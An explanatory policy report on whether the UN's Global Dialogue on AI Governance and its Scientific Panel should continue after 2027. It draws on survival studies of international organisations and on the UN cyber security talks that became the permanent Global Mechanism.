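# Standing international bodies on AI, and the lessons of earlier science and technology panels

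## The UN's AI Dialogue and Scientific Panel, and the decision due in 2027

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue) is an annual United Nations meeting, up to two days long, where governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss how to govern artificial intelligence. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) is a group of 40 experts who write a report each year and present it to the Dialogue. The UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, created both in August 2025.

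The first Dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026, and the second will be in New York in May 2027. Later that year the Assembly may decide whether the Dialogue and the Panel continue, and on what terms. Governments have faced the same kind of decision over climate change, the ozone layer, weapons and cyber security. After a first meeting, they can drop the matter, meet again, give tasks to smaller groups, or set up a permanent forum with scientists attached.

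### Kinds of body, and two senses of "tracking progress"

In UN usage, a dialogue is a meeting for exchanging views. It may end with a summary, but attending creates no obligations. The UN's *FAQ* on the AI process describes the Dialogue as neither a regulatory nor an enforcement body.

A standing forum meets regularly, has no end date and takes up new questions as they arise. One example is the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly gathering on internet policy that became permanent only in December 2025 (Schoemaker, 2026, *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*).

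A working group is a smaller or more specialised group that a larger body assigns a defined task, often with a deadline. The UN's Commission on Science and Technology for Development has one on data governance.

A scientific panel is a group of experts who weigh existing research for policymakers, without adding new research, in reports called scientific assessments. The UN's AI Panel is the most relevant example here.

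One institution can combine several of these. The UN's Global Mechanism on cyber security is a standing forum with thematic groups that do its detailed work. According to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a set of meeting summaries from the UN's disarmament research institute, the Mechanism held its first substantive plenary on 20–24 July 2026, two weeks after the AI meeting in Geneva. Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador to the UN, chaired the cyber plenary and had just co-chaired the AI Dialogue, which has no such groups. The difference lies in the two forums' mandates, the texts that set out what each body may do, who belongs to it, how it decides and how long it lasts.

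People who want an international body to "track progress" on AI may have either of two jobs in mind. One is following what AI systems can do and how fast that is changing. The Panel did some of this in its first report, where it put the doubling time of AI agents' capacity on software tasks at roughly four to seven months (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

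The other job is finding out whether governments and companies have done what they promised. In the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on digital cooperation, states promised to meet again to "assess progress against its objectives" (quoted in the United Nations' *Follow-up and review action 13*). UN staff also keep a map of who is implementing the Compact and a system for tracking milestones, both shown in the slides of UNCTAD's *The Global Digital Compact* (2025).

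Following the technology and checking promises require different people and material. Scientists can follow the technology largely from published research and tests. Checking promises requires a list of specific commitments and some access to whoever made them. The Dialogue has not yet produced such a list.

### From an advisory body to a resolution

The process began in 2023, when the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, convened a temporary High-Level Advisory Body on AI. The body finished its work in 2024 with a report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. Its members proposed a scientific panel and a global dialogue open to every country. Governments took up both ideas in September 2024, when they adopted the Global Digital Compact. Paragraph 56, whose text appears in ITU's *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*, commits them to establish the Panel and initiate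 the Dialogue "within the United Nations". Governments left almost everything else about the two bodies to later negotiation.

That negotiation took most of a year. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, from Spain's Foreign Ministry, it began in November 2024, when the President of the General Assembly asked the ambassadors of Spain and Costa Rica to lead it. The United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* lists a first consultation in January 2025, followed by an outline, a full "zero draft" and four revisions. Three changes made during the negotiation bear directly on the choice governments face in 2027.

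Drafts of the resolution included working groups for the Panel, dropped them, and then restored them. The United Nations (2025) issued an outline in February that allowed for them, as did the zero draft of 19 March. The zero draft proposed a far more elaborate Panel, with a 20-member committee of experts and a 40-member advisory committee, according to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, from a civil society project on digital policy. The working groups were gone by the second revision, in early June. The third revision restored them and added an explicit limit to non-military AI, as Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* records. Negotiators were clearly familiar with provisions for working groups and willing to argue about them.

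Governments also dropped a proposed "Plenary on AI", to which the Panel would have reported twice a year under the first revision. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* shows that this change came in June and left the Panel to report to the Assembly's ordinary plenary.

The last and largest change came in the fourth revision, which removed a plan for a "Resolution on AI governance". Paragraph 8 of the draft that the United Nations (2025) circulated in June had called for consultations on this resolution, which the Assembly would adopt before it reviewed the Compact in 2027. CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* singles out the removal as the revision's main substantive change. The final text instead has "common understandings", a phrase with no fixed legal meaning. On 17 July Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025),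 the two ambassadors in charge, put the fourth revision under a silence procedure, meaning that it would count as agreed unless a state objected by one o'clock the next afternoon.

### What resolution 79/325 provides

The Assembly adopted the final text by consensus on 26 August 2025. Resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), fills four pages. Its main terms are these:

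| | The Panel | The Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | 40 experts, serving in a personal capacity for three years | Governments and "all relevant stakeholders" |
| Meetings | No fixed number; updates to the Assembly up to twice a year | Up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York |
| Leadership | Two co-chairs, whom the members elect, and up to three vice-chairs | Two co-chairs for each Dialogue, whom the President of the Assembly appoints |
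| Output | One summary report a year, with thematic briefs if the Panel wants them | A co-chairs' summary each year; common understandings due from the second co-chairs |
| Working groups | "As needed" | No provision |
| Subject | Non-military AI only | Non-military AI only |

The Panel's report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it may set out the evidence on a risk, or on how well a policy has worked, but may not tell governments which policy to adopt. The Secretary-General drew up the list of members after an open call, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026.

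The military exclusion is in a preamble clause that covers the Panel, the Dialogue and the resolution itself. It removes some of the most contested uses of AI from the agenda, but Guterres still renewed his call for controls on autonomous weapons in his opening speech in Geneva.

The Assembly chose a light design for the Dialogue. It meets alongside existing UN conferences rather than in a session of its own. Both the Dialogue and the Panel must rely on "existing resources", supplemented by voluntary contributions. The Dialogue covers seven subjects, including safe and trustworthy systems, human rights and open-source models. The co-chairs write the summary, and governments do not negotiate it. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*, an explainer for civil society groups, points out that this lowers the summary's political weight. The lack of negotiation also makes the summary easy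 to produce, since no government can block a sentence in it.

Under paragraph 8, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue must hold "intergovernmental consultations" to agree on common understandings about priority areas for international AI governance. Companies and civil society may contribute, but only governments take part in the agreement. This will be the first substantive text that the process requires states to agree among themselves. The Assembly did not specify the text's length or legal form, or what happens if the consultations fail.

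Paragraph 1 of the resolution lets the Panel create working groups, but no paragraph gives the Dialogue the same power. Apart from the consultations on common understandings, the resolution sets out no work for the Dialogue between its annual meetings, the period that UN officials call intersessional. It does not prohibit such work, however. The first co-chairs ran six months of consultations before Geneva, though the resolution did not require them to, and drew more than 1,500 written submissions, by the count of Tanner and colleagues. But a consultation leaves two ambassadors to handle all the submissions, while a working group has members, a task and a date for reporting back. If governments want the Dialogue to have working groups, the safe course is to write them into its mandate.

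Under paragraph 12, the "continuation of the terms of reference" of both bodies "may be considered and decided upon by the General Assembly" during the review of the Compact. Diplomats usually choose between a sunset clause, which ends a body on a set date unless its members renew it, and a review clause, which reopens how a body works without putting its existence in question.

Paragraph 12 raises the possibility of a decision on continuation but sets no end date, and the word "may" leaves the Assembly free not to decide. The February 2025 outline went less far, providing only that the Panel's structure might be reviewed in 2027.

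Readers of the resolution have drawn different conclusions from this. Participants at a July 2026 discussion, which Tanner and colleagues summarise, said that the Panel has three years while the Dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more. That is a fair description of the practical position, because paragraph 6 names host events only for 2026 and 2027. But paragraph 5 suggests a continuing mandate, because the Assembly decided there to convene the Dialogue "annually", with no final year, and the venues in paragraph 6 are only where it will "initially" meet.

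The three-year term applies to the Panel's 40 members. The resolution sets no end date for the Panel itself, which the United Nations calls a standing mechanism. Under the resolution's text, neither the Panel nor the Dialogue expires if the General Assembly does nothing in 2027. But the Dialogue would be hard to convene without a host event, co-chairs or a new political decision, and governments that wanted it to lapse could argue that its mandate had run out.

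### The first Dialogue, Geneva, 6–7 July 2026

The co-chairs counted over 3,000 people at the meeting. A total of 163 countries sent delegations, and more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 organisations took part, according to the co-chairs' summary as reported in CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of over 4,200 participants and more than 170 countries. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), on the European Journal of International Law's blog EJIL: Talk!, gives the same number of participants as the EEAS and "nearly 170" states. The figure of 193 that sometimes appears is the number of states entitled to attend.

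The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) refer to American "absence" and then, more accurately, describe the country as outside or peripheral to the Dialogue. Its working-level participation was still limited for a country where much of the leading AI development happens.

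The co-chairs, López and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, had grouped the resolution's seven subjects into four clusters: opportunities and implications; the divides between countries; safe, secure and trustworthy AI, along with the compatibility of national approaches; and human rights and oversight. The Panel presented a preliminary report, and plenary discussions on each cluster followed.

Their summary came out on 8 September and runs to 18 pages, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), from a research centre at New York University. The co-chairs found four areas of "emerging convergence", and the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the passage:

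- AI holds real promise for development and for people's lives, provided that governments weigh the opportunities against the risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, connectivity, skills and institutions still shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so investment and cooperation are essential.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, need attention throughout the life cycle of an AI system.
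- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN, with its universal membership, is a distinctive place to bring existing efforts closer together.

Most of this list would have been hard to oppose even before the Geneva meeting, so its omissions are more informative. Three of the four clusters have a clear counterpart in the list, but the fourth, safe, secure and trustworthy AI, does not. The list treats risk as something to weigh against opportunity and mentions harm mainly in relation to children. The consultations before the meeting may help explain the gap. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

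The agreement on human rights also looks weaker in the national statements than in the summary. The blog EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights in the statements of Japan, Türkiye or the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay cited international human rights law. It concludes that a rights-based approach divides governments.

That may put it too strongly, since a short speech can leave out a subject without opposing it, and all these states had allowed a resolution to pass that includes human rights among the Dialogue's topics. As Schoemaker mentions, Uruguay's representative delivered the Group of 77's statement. That statement did not refer to human rights, but Uruguay's own national statement did. A bloc's statement includes only what all its members will sign, so it may leave out much that many of them believe.

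Governments left Geneva agreeing that the UN is a good place to discuss AI, but they still disagreed about what sort of body should hold those discussions. The co-chairs wrote that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", a line that the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) highlights. Paragraph 12 puts the question of institutional form before the Assembly.

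### The calendar to 2029

On 16 October 2026, the President of the General Assembly appointed the second pair of co-chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of the Republic of Korea. They will chair the Dialogue in New York on 3–4 May 2027, alongside the UN's annual forum on science, technology and innovation, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The Panel's next annual report will inform the Dialogue.

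The high-level review of the Global Digital Compact follows in September 2027, about four months after the New York meeting, although some accounts, including the UN's own FAQ, say the two coincide. The gap matters because the co-chairs have to deliver the common understandings in time for the review. Their predecessors needed two months after the Geneva meeting to publish a summary that no government had to approve.

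Much about the review is undecided, including its scope, which depends on co-facilitators whom the President of the Assembly appoints. Schoemaker argues that a broad review could assess the whole patchwork of international arrangements on digital technology, while a narrow one would cover little beyond the Compact's own paragraphs. In December 2025, at the twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society, states encouraged the 2027 meeting to also consider how well the Summit process and the Compact fit together, according to IISD's *UNGA Adopts Outcome of High-level Meeting on WSIS+20*. The future of the AI Dialogue will therefore compete for attention with connectivity, data and cyber security, under a Secretary-General who takes office only on 1 January 2027.

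When the Assembly takes up paragraph 12, it will have at most four days of Dialogue meetings to judge by. The Panel members' terms, counted from their appointment, end in February 2029, so they will still have well over a year to serve. If the Assembly let the Dialogue lapse and left the Panel as it is, the members would still have to produce a report in 2028, and the resolution would require them to present it at the Dialogue, which would no longer exist.

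## Deciding whether talks should continue after the first meeting

After a first round of talks, governments can stop and leave the subject to other bodies. They can also agree to a fixed number of further meetings and then decide again, or make the talks permanent, so that meetings continue until someone acts to end them.

The options differ mainly in who has to win the next vote. A body with a sunset clause ends unless its supporters gather a majority to renew it, while a body with an open-ended mandate continues until its critics gather a majority to close it. Where a body decides by consensus, a single state can block renewal or closure, but the General Assembly can vote, as it did on this subject in March 2026.

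The UN General Assembly adopted new rules for creating and reviewing UN mandates by 168 votes to 4, with Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua and Russia against (UN India, 2026). Under its *UN 80 resolution on Mandate Creation, Implementation and Review* (2026), all new and renewed mandates are to have a review clause, and member states should consider reviews every three to five years. "Retirement clauses", which are similar to sunset clauses, are to be included only "as appropriate".

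Member states also reaffirmed that a mandate stays valid until the UN has fully carried it out or it expires on its own terms. This strengthens the view that the Dialogue would not lapse if the Assembly took no decision on it. If the Assembly renews the Dialogue in 2027 and follows its own guidance, the first review will fall between 2030 and 2032.

### The case for continuing

Four premises support further meetings: AI keeps changing, trust and expertise build up over time, promises need follow-up, and small states need a calendar they can plan around. Each is true to some degree, but they justify different kinds of body.

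AI keeps changing. At the doubling rate in the Panel's first report, the capacity of AI agents on software tasks would grow roughly three- to sixfold in the ten months between the Geneva and New York meetings. That is a good reason to want fresh information, but the Panel could publish it without a conference. Changes in AI are a reason for governments to meet again only if the new facts might affect their decisions.

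Aneja and Gupta argue that researchers, affected communities and international institutions had already documented many harms before the Dialogue existed. They want the Dialogue to separate those harms from questions that still need deliberation, and to use the documented harms to set clearer expectations for companies and governments.

*Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) reviews the long history of the premise about trust and expertise in the study of international relations. Founding an institution is expensive, so states tend to keep one that works tolerably. Officials get better at using it, and the institution becomes more valuable as more states adapt their conduct to its norms. Some scholars add that repeated contact changes what officials consider normal.

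These gains depend on the same people, or at least the same offices, coming back. The Dialogue changes its co-chairs every year, while the Panel's members serve together for three years, so they have a better chance of building trust and shared knowledge than the diplomats who receive their report. Anyone who defends the Dialogue for these gains should also want it to have some permanent staff or longer terms for its co-chairs.

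Promises need follow-up, but the common understandings due in 2027 may not contain any. Regular meetings also do not guarantee that promises are kept.

Gray (2026), in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, describes the Caribbean Community (CARICOM), a regional organisation that dates from 1973. It regularly holds meetings and issues plans and communiqués, but the region's leaders lament that governments carry out so little of this. Its secretariat has no real enforcement power, and members often send delegates who cannot commit their governments. By contrast, states made specific pledges at the Nuclear Security Summits, but the summits ended in 2016.

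A fixed calendar helps small states because an improvised process favours governments with enough diplomats to follow it. Aneja and Gupta report that more than half of the written suggestions before the Geneva meeting came from Asia and Africa, so an open channel attracts people outside the groups that usually take part. However, civil society groups sent the largest share of submissions, so the figure is better evidence of public interest than of small foreign ministries' capacity to participate.

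### The case for stopping

The best-supported objection is that bodies outlive their use. The United Nations' *Report of the Mandate Implementation Review* (2025) examined nearly 4,000 active mandates and found that more than 85 per cent had no instructions on review or termination. More than 30 per cent of the subjects covered by General Assembly resolutions in 1990 were still covered in 2024. Since 2010, more than half of the resolutions on recurring subjects have repeated over 80 per cent of the previous text. The Global Observatory's *The Mandate Trap* (2025) concludes from these figures that renewing mandates has become a ritual.

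Review clauses may not fix this, because the UN staff also noticed a tendency to renew mandates by default even where the review instructions are clear. Member states have been trying to prune mandates since 1954, and their last major attempt, begun after a 2005 summit, did not produce the results they wanted.

Long duration is still only weak evidence that talks are useless. Many of the problems on the Assembly's agenda have persisted for as long as it has been passing resolutions about them, and UN staff point out that repeated discussions can build consensus without producing a text.

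A body can also lose its purpose and find another. Gray's example is the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation, which the United States set up in 1948 to run the Marshall Plan, its programme of aid to rebuild Europe. When the money ran down in the mid to late 1950s, members kept meeting but produced less and less, and their talks on a European free trade area failed. A reviewer in 1958 might well have closed it, but members used the meetings to negotiate a new role. In 1961 the organisation became the OECD, which now collects economic data and reviews its members' policies. Gray chose this case to illustrate a point, so it shows that an idle forum can recover but not how often that happens.

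Critics also argue that talk replaces action. Aneja and Gupta come close to this when they write that the main challenge is no longer to open more avenues for conversation but to act on what people already know. To show that a meeting displaces action, a critic would need to identify money, staff or political pressure that would otherwise have been put to better use. The UN Secretariat spent more than $360 million on the direct costs of meetings and reports in 2024, over a tenth of its regular budget, and about one in five of the items that the Assembly discusses every year led to no resolution or decision. The Dialogue's two days account for very little of such spending.

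Gray argues that a body may produce little either because governments don't want it to do more or because they want more than its staff can deliver. If governments are unwilling, closing the Dialogue would save some money but would not make them act.

Governments may be willing to make commitments on at least one subject. EJIL: Talk! compared the national statements in Geneva and identified universal access to AI, along with the ability to govern it, as a recurring theme that could deliver some commitments. On that subject, the complaint that the Dialogue is only talk is a better reason to change what it produces than to end it.

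A permanent forum lets negotiators put off every hard choice until next year, which is a problem because they often make concessions only when time is about to run out. The talks that created the Dialogue fit this pattern, since they closed with a one-day deadline for objections.

But that was a deadline for a text, and a permanent body can set those too. The Dialogue already has one for its common understandings. A deadline for the body itself gives a government that dislikes the talks a reason to wait them out, and it uses up negotiating time on whether to renew the body, as happened repeatedly in the UN's cyber security talks.

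A group of NGOs has also objected on principle to standardised, automatic end dates for human rights mandates. In a joint submission to the UN's mandate review, published by the International Service for Human Rights (ISHR, 2026), they argued that the needs and assessments of victims should decide whether such a mandate continues. This argument has less force for a forum like the Dialogue, which does not investigate abuses or protect anyone directly.

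Finally, small delegations are overstretched. The UN supported 27,000 meetings in 2024 and more than 240 intergovernmental bodies in 2025. In the debate on the March 2026 resolution, the representative of Solomon Islands, speaking for the Pacific Islands Forum, said that delegations like theirs most needed a "more streamlined, coherent and accessible" UN, according to the UN transcript.

The small states that would gain most from a predictable calendar would also struggle most with a crowded one. The Dialogue's annual meeting takes little work, but the consultations before Geneva took more, and working groups would add to that. A permanent forum helps these states if it lets them skip other meetings, which depends on whether governments close or merge other forums when they renew the Dialogue.

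### How long international bodies last

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni listed 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005 and recorded which still existed in 2015. She included only organisations with at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. She counted an organisation as dead if its members had dissolved, merged or replaced it, its treaty had expired, or it had been inactive for more than ten years. By that standard, 218 of the 561, or 39 per cent, had died.

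That figure overstates how fragile international cooperation is. Successors replaced 61 of the organisations that ended, and another 40 merged with or were absorbed into another body. About one in five of all the organisations ended without a formal successor: members dissolved 58, let 48 gradually stop operating and allowed four to expire. Only 47 organisations, about 8 per cent of the total, ended within ten years of their founding.

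Most founders never set an end date. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni did not record how many organisations started with one, or how often members extended it, so the four expiries do not show that sunset clauses rarely end organisations.

Of the organisations with global membership, 28 per cent died, compared with 41 per cent of regional ones. Technical and scientific organisations had a lower risk of dying than most. Organisations with many members also tended to last longer, but Eilstrup-Sangiovanni warns that this may be because successful organisations attract members.

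A body can survive without doing much. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, studied 70 international economic organisations between 1948 and 2013 and classified each one, year by year, as alive, a zombie or dead. An organisation was alive if it held at least one meeting that year and its members traded with one another at least as much as a standard economic model predicted from their size, distance, language and history. It was a zombie if it remained active but its members traded less than predicted. It was dead if the *Yearbook of International Organizations* left it out or listed it as inactive. About 52 per cent were alive, 38 per cent were zombies and 10 per cent were dead.

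These shares depend heavily on the measure used. Trade between countries rises and falls for many reasons outside a secretariat's control. An organisation that has moved on to other work can also look like a zombie. The Economic Community of West African States never did much for trade, but it became one of Africa's main peacekeeping organisations. An organisation's category can also change. The Arab Maghreb Union, for example, met in full in 2012 for the first time in 18 years.

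Both Gray's study and a later one suggest that staff matter. In Gray's data, organisations were more likely to be alive if their secretariats could act independently and had offices in cities where good staff would want to live. Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, followed a sample of 150 organisations from 1815 to 2014 and found that the size of the secretariat was the only significant predictor of death. Organisations with larger secretariats were more likely to survive. They found no effect from flexibility clauses, a category that included sunset clauses, amendment procedures and withdrawal rules.

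Debre and Dijkstra concede that the link between staff size and survival may be partly circular, because powerful states may give large secretariats to the organisations they already intend to keep. Even so, negotiators who spend weeks on the wording of a renewal clause and then fund the body from "existing resources" may be neglecting staffing, which could matter more.

American reluctance need not end the Dialogue either. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, doubt a general link between members withdrawing and organisations dying, because most organisations can do without any one member and the remaining members may unite. But the Dialogue could survive without serious American participation and still have little influence over the most advanced AI systems.

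These numbers may not fully apply to the Dialogue. It would not qualify for Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's list, which leaves out ad hoc conferences and any body created by an existing organisation. She cites earlier research finding that bodies created by existing organisations died at a significantly higher rate between 1981 and 1992. In some ways the Dialogue looks more like what Vabulas and Snidal (2020) call an informal intergovernmental organisation, such as the G20, which has recurring high-level meetings but no treaty or permanent secretariat. The survival studies mostly leave out that type too.

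The UN's own bodies are a closer comparison. Over about a decade, member states created more than 60 of them and discontinued more than 50, according to the United Nations' mandate review. The number discontinued is about a fifth of the current total, so ending a UN body is fairly routine. It is unclear from the review how many of them closed because they had finished a planned task, which would not be a sign of failure.

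These base rates suggest that a forum that wins renewal will probably still exist ten years later, though the odds are worse for one without its own staff. They don't measure whether the forum will be worth keeping. In Gray's sample, idle organisations outnumbered dead ones by almost four to one, so the Dialogue is more likely to fail by meeting every year without producing anything that anyone uses than by shutting down.

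### Two assessments that stopped

Counting how many bodies survive also leaves out what governments lose when a useful one ends. Two large scientific assessments give some idea of that loss, because each finished its work without a mandate to continue.

The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, called for by UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan, ran from 2001 to 2005. More than 1,300 experts took part and concluded that people were degrading or overusing about 60 per cent of the natural benefits they had examined, such as fresh water and fish stocks. The project then closed. After several years of consultation, governments founded a permanent body for the same field in April 2012, the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES). It published its first global assessment in 2019.

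Policymakers therefore waited 14 years for a second global assessment of comparable scope. A permanent body would have shortened that wait. If one had started in 2005 and worked at the same speed as IPBES, which took seven years from its founding to its first global assessment, it would have reported in about 2012. But governments probably would not have agreed to one in 2005, because they had not negotiated the Millennium Assessment's conclusions and needed time to settle how much control they would have over a permanent successor.

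The World Bank and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization started the International Assessment of Agricultural Knowledge, Science and Technology for Development (IAASTD), and about 400 experts wrote it. The assessment gave small farmers and ecological methods a prominent place and was cautious about genetically modified crops. Monsanto and Syngenta, two of the largest seed and pesticide companies, left before it was finished. When governments met in Johannesburg in April 2008 to approve the results, 58 did so, but Australia, Canada and the United States withheld full approval.

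IAASTD had no direct successor. The closest is the expert panel that governments added to the UN's Committee on World Food Security when they reformed it the following year, but that panel reports on narrower topics. The main loss was the chance for a second round, in which the experts could have answered their critics or changed their conclusions as new evidence came in. A permanent mandate would have allowed one, but it would not have won over three major farm exporters, who might have fought the first report harder if they had expected the panel to be permanent.

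The expert panels on biodiversity and agriculture both disbanded after delivering a report. Enough governments wanted another global assessment of biodiversity that they built an institution for it, but this did not happen for agriculture. A permanent panel on biodiversity would have saved time, whereas one on agriculture would have continued while some of the governments that mattered most rejected its work.

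### When one meeting is enough, and when a series should end

A single meeting is enough if all of these conditions hold:

- The facts behind the decision are unlikely to change much over the next few years.
- Participants can finish the job at the meeting, or hand it to a named body that has agreed to take it on.
- Somebody already has the task of checking any promises that governments make there.
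- Somebody has the authority to call another meeting quickly if circumstances change.

AI fails the first condition on the questions of what the systems can do and how safe they are. Gaps between countries in computing power and skills change more slowly. The second condition matters more for those gaps, because a fund or agency could take over the work if governments chose one. A forum may therefore have good reason to keep meeting on some subjects and hand others to another body.

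It takes longer to tell whether a repeated meeting has stopped being useful. In the 2026 brief, Gray suggests comparing a body's meetings and outputs with its own past over several periods. Steady meetings with falling output suggest stagnation, while a fall in both suggests decline. Gray stresses that a busy body is not necessarily an effective one, so a reviewer also needs to find out whether anyone uses what it produces. Each warning sign has a possible innocent explanation:

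| Warning sign | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|
| Meetings continue while outputs shrink | Members are renegotiating the body's role, as in Europe before 1961 |
| Each year's text largely repeats the last | A small change in wording may alter what staff or governments have to do |
| Governments send more junior delegates, or delegates who cannot commit them | The work has become technical and needs specialists |
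| No law, standard, budget or decision elsewhere draws on the results | The results are recent, or governments use them without citing them |
| Other forums settle the same questions first | Those forums rely on groundwork from this one |

If several signs persist through two or three meetings and innocent explanations have been ruled out, the remedy depends on the cause. More money and staff may solve the problem if governments want more than the current staff can deliver. If governments do not want more, a new structure will not help, and it is sensible either to close the body or to let it meet rarely and cheaply in case interest returns.

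The Assembly can apply the four conditions in 2027, but it cannot yet look for most of the warning signs, because two meetings are too few to show a trend. It can still make sure that a later review has the evidence it needs. In March 2026 member states committed to reviews that focus on outcomes and impact as well as activities. For the Dialogue, that would mean asking UN staff to record from the start who attends and with what authority, how the texts change from year to year, and which governments or organisations act on them.

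## How temporary UN talks on cyber security and the internet became permanent

The General Assembly has already faced a similar choice over cyber security. Between 2004 and 2025 it ran its talks through eight temporary bodies, and governments repeatedly had to decide what would come next. In July 2025 they agreed to replace these bodies with a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism. Five months later the Assembly also made permanent the Internet Governance Forum, which had met annually for almost twenty years without taking decisions.

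### Eight temporary bodies

Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, traces the talks to a Russian initiative in the late 1990s. From 2004 the Assembly used groups of governmental experts, which are small UN study groups whose members are named by governments. Each group met in private, usually for about two years, and could issue a report only if all its members agreed. The five permanent members of the Security Council had seats, and the other seats, which grew from ten to twenty, went to states from different regions. *UN Cyber OEWG Ends after Five-Year Run*, published by the Indian defence research institute MP-IDSA, records complaints that this format was opaque and exclusive.

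Most of the rules that states still discuss came from these small groups. In 2013 a group of 15 agreed that international law, and the UN Charter in particular, applies in cyberspace, which Diplo's *OEWG and Cybersecurity Negotiations* (2025) describes as a breakthrough. Two years later another group wrote 11 voluntary norms, under which states should not attack infrastructure that the public depends on or the teams that respond to cyber emergencies. The Assembly endorsed the norms by consensus. But two of the six expert groups, the first and the fifth, finished without an agreed report.

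In 2018 the General Assembly split the talks between two groups. Russia and its supporters had proposed an open-ended working group, which any member state could join, while the United States and its supporters had proposed a sixth expert group. The vote was 119 to 46 for the working group and 138 to 12 for the expert group, according to Mráz and Filipová in *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT* (2026), a UNIDIR history edited by Dominioni and Persi Paoli. Since the UN has 193 members, at least 64 must have voted for both. Many governments wanted the talks to continue and would accept either format. Small delegations then had to follow two sets of meetings on the same subject.

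Both bodies adopted reports by consensus in 2021. By then the Assembly had already approved another working group, with a five-year mandate. Russia and its partners had proposed it while the existing group was still discussing what should come next, and the resolution passed in committee by 104 votes to 50, with 20 abstentions. Many members of the new group had therefore opposed its creation when it began in 2021, but four years later it agreed on its own successor by consensus.

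### How yearly reports built agreement on a successor

The 2021 working group's mandate included establishing "regular institutional dialogue with the broad participation of States", so part of its job was to design what would follow it. It also had to submit a progress report every year, and each report needed consensus.

Governments started far apart. France and its partners wanted a "Programme of Action", a permanent platform that would concentrate on putting the existing norms into practice. Russia and Iran preferred another working group with an end date, and wanted room to negotiate new rules, including legally binding ones. Over four years the reports narrowed the disagreement:

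| Report | What states agreed about the successor | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Continuity matters, and discussion of the options should go on | The whole design |
| July 2023 | One permanent, state-led body under the UN | Structure, functions and procedures |
| July 2024 | Five-year cycles, yearly plenaries, thematic groups, a consensus rule and a secretariat | The name, the thematic groups' number and subjects, and detailed rules for outside organisations |
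| July 2025 | The name, two thematic groups and the rules for outside organisations | Who would lead the groups, how they would work and how often they would report |

The talks nearly stalled in the first year because states disagreed about letting companies and civil society groups attend, and so could not adopt a programme of work. They settled the dispute only in April 2022. That December, the Assembly once again adopted two competing resolutions. France's resolution, which advanced the Programme of Action, passed by 156 votes to 7. Russia's, which called on states to develop all proposals inside the working group, passed by 112 to 52. At least 75 states voted for both.

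The two votes meant there could be parallel forums after 2025, which few delegations wanted. According to Mráz and Filipová, this kept negotiators under pressure to agree on one body. The next annual report, in July 2023, described the successor as "single-track".

The chair, Burhan Gafoor of Singapore, began with general principles, on which states could agree fairly easily, and left the subjects of the thematic groups until last. Before each session he sent delegations a list of guiding questions. UN staff compiled the views of about 40 states on the design. Delegates gradually stopped defending rival proposals by name and argued instead about features, such as how often a plenary should meet. The working title they agreed in 2024, an "open-ended action-oriented permanent mechanism", combined words from both camps.

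The Assembly endorsed each progress report by consensus, which made it awkward for governments to go back on what they had agreed. A government that wanted to reopen the five-year cycle in July 2025 would have had to reject something it had already accepted twice, in the working group a year earlier and then in the Assembly. Meyer also thinks the final report was easier to adopt because each report built on the ones before it.

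The effect of the reports is hard to separate from the effect of the threat of two forums. That threat gave states a reason to compromise, but it had also existed in 2018, when the Assembly created two bodies anyway. Unlike earlier negotiators, the 2021 group had a five-year mandate, which is unusually long for UN security talks, and a chance each year to put partial agreement in writing.

The long mandate may also have helped more governments take part. Dominioni and Persi Paoli (2026), in *Cross-sectional analysis and conclusions*, count 77 states that spoke at the first session and 88 at the eleventh and last. They also say that training and simulation exercises helped delegations discuss the substance better.

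States agreed more easily on the Global Mechanism's design because they postponed their dispute over its purpose. Its mandate allows work on carrying out existing norms or developing new ones, without ranking the two. Mráz and Filipová call this an "architecture-first" outcome and warn that the Mechanism's value may depend less on its design than on how states use it.

The AI Dialogue has no comparable series of agreed texts. Governments will have little time to settle a design in stages unless they start before the New York meeting or leave some of the work until after the 2027 review.

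### What the Global Mechanism looks like

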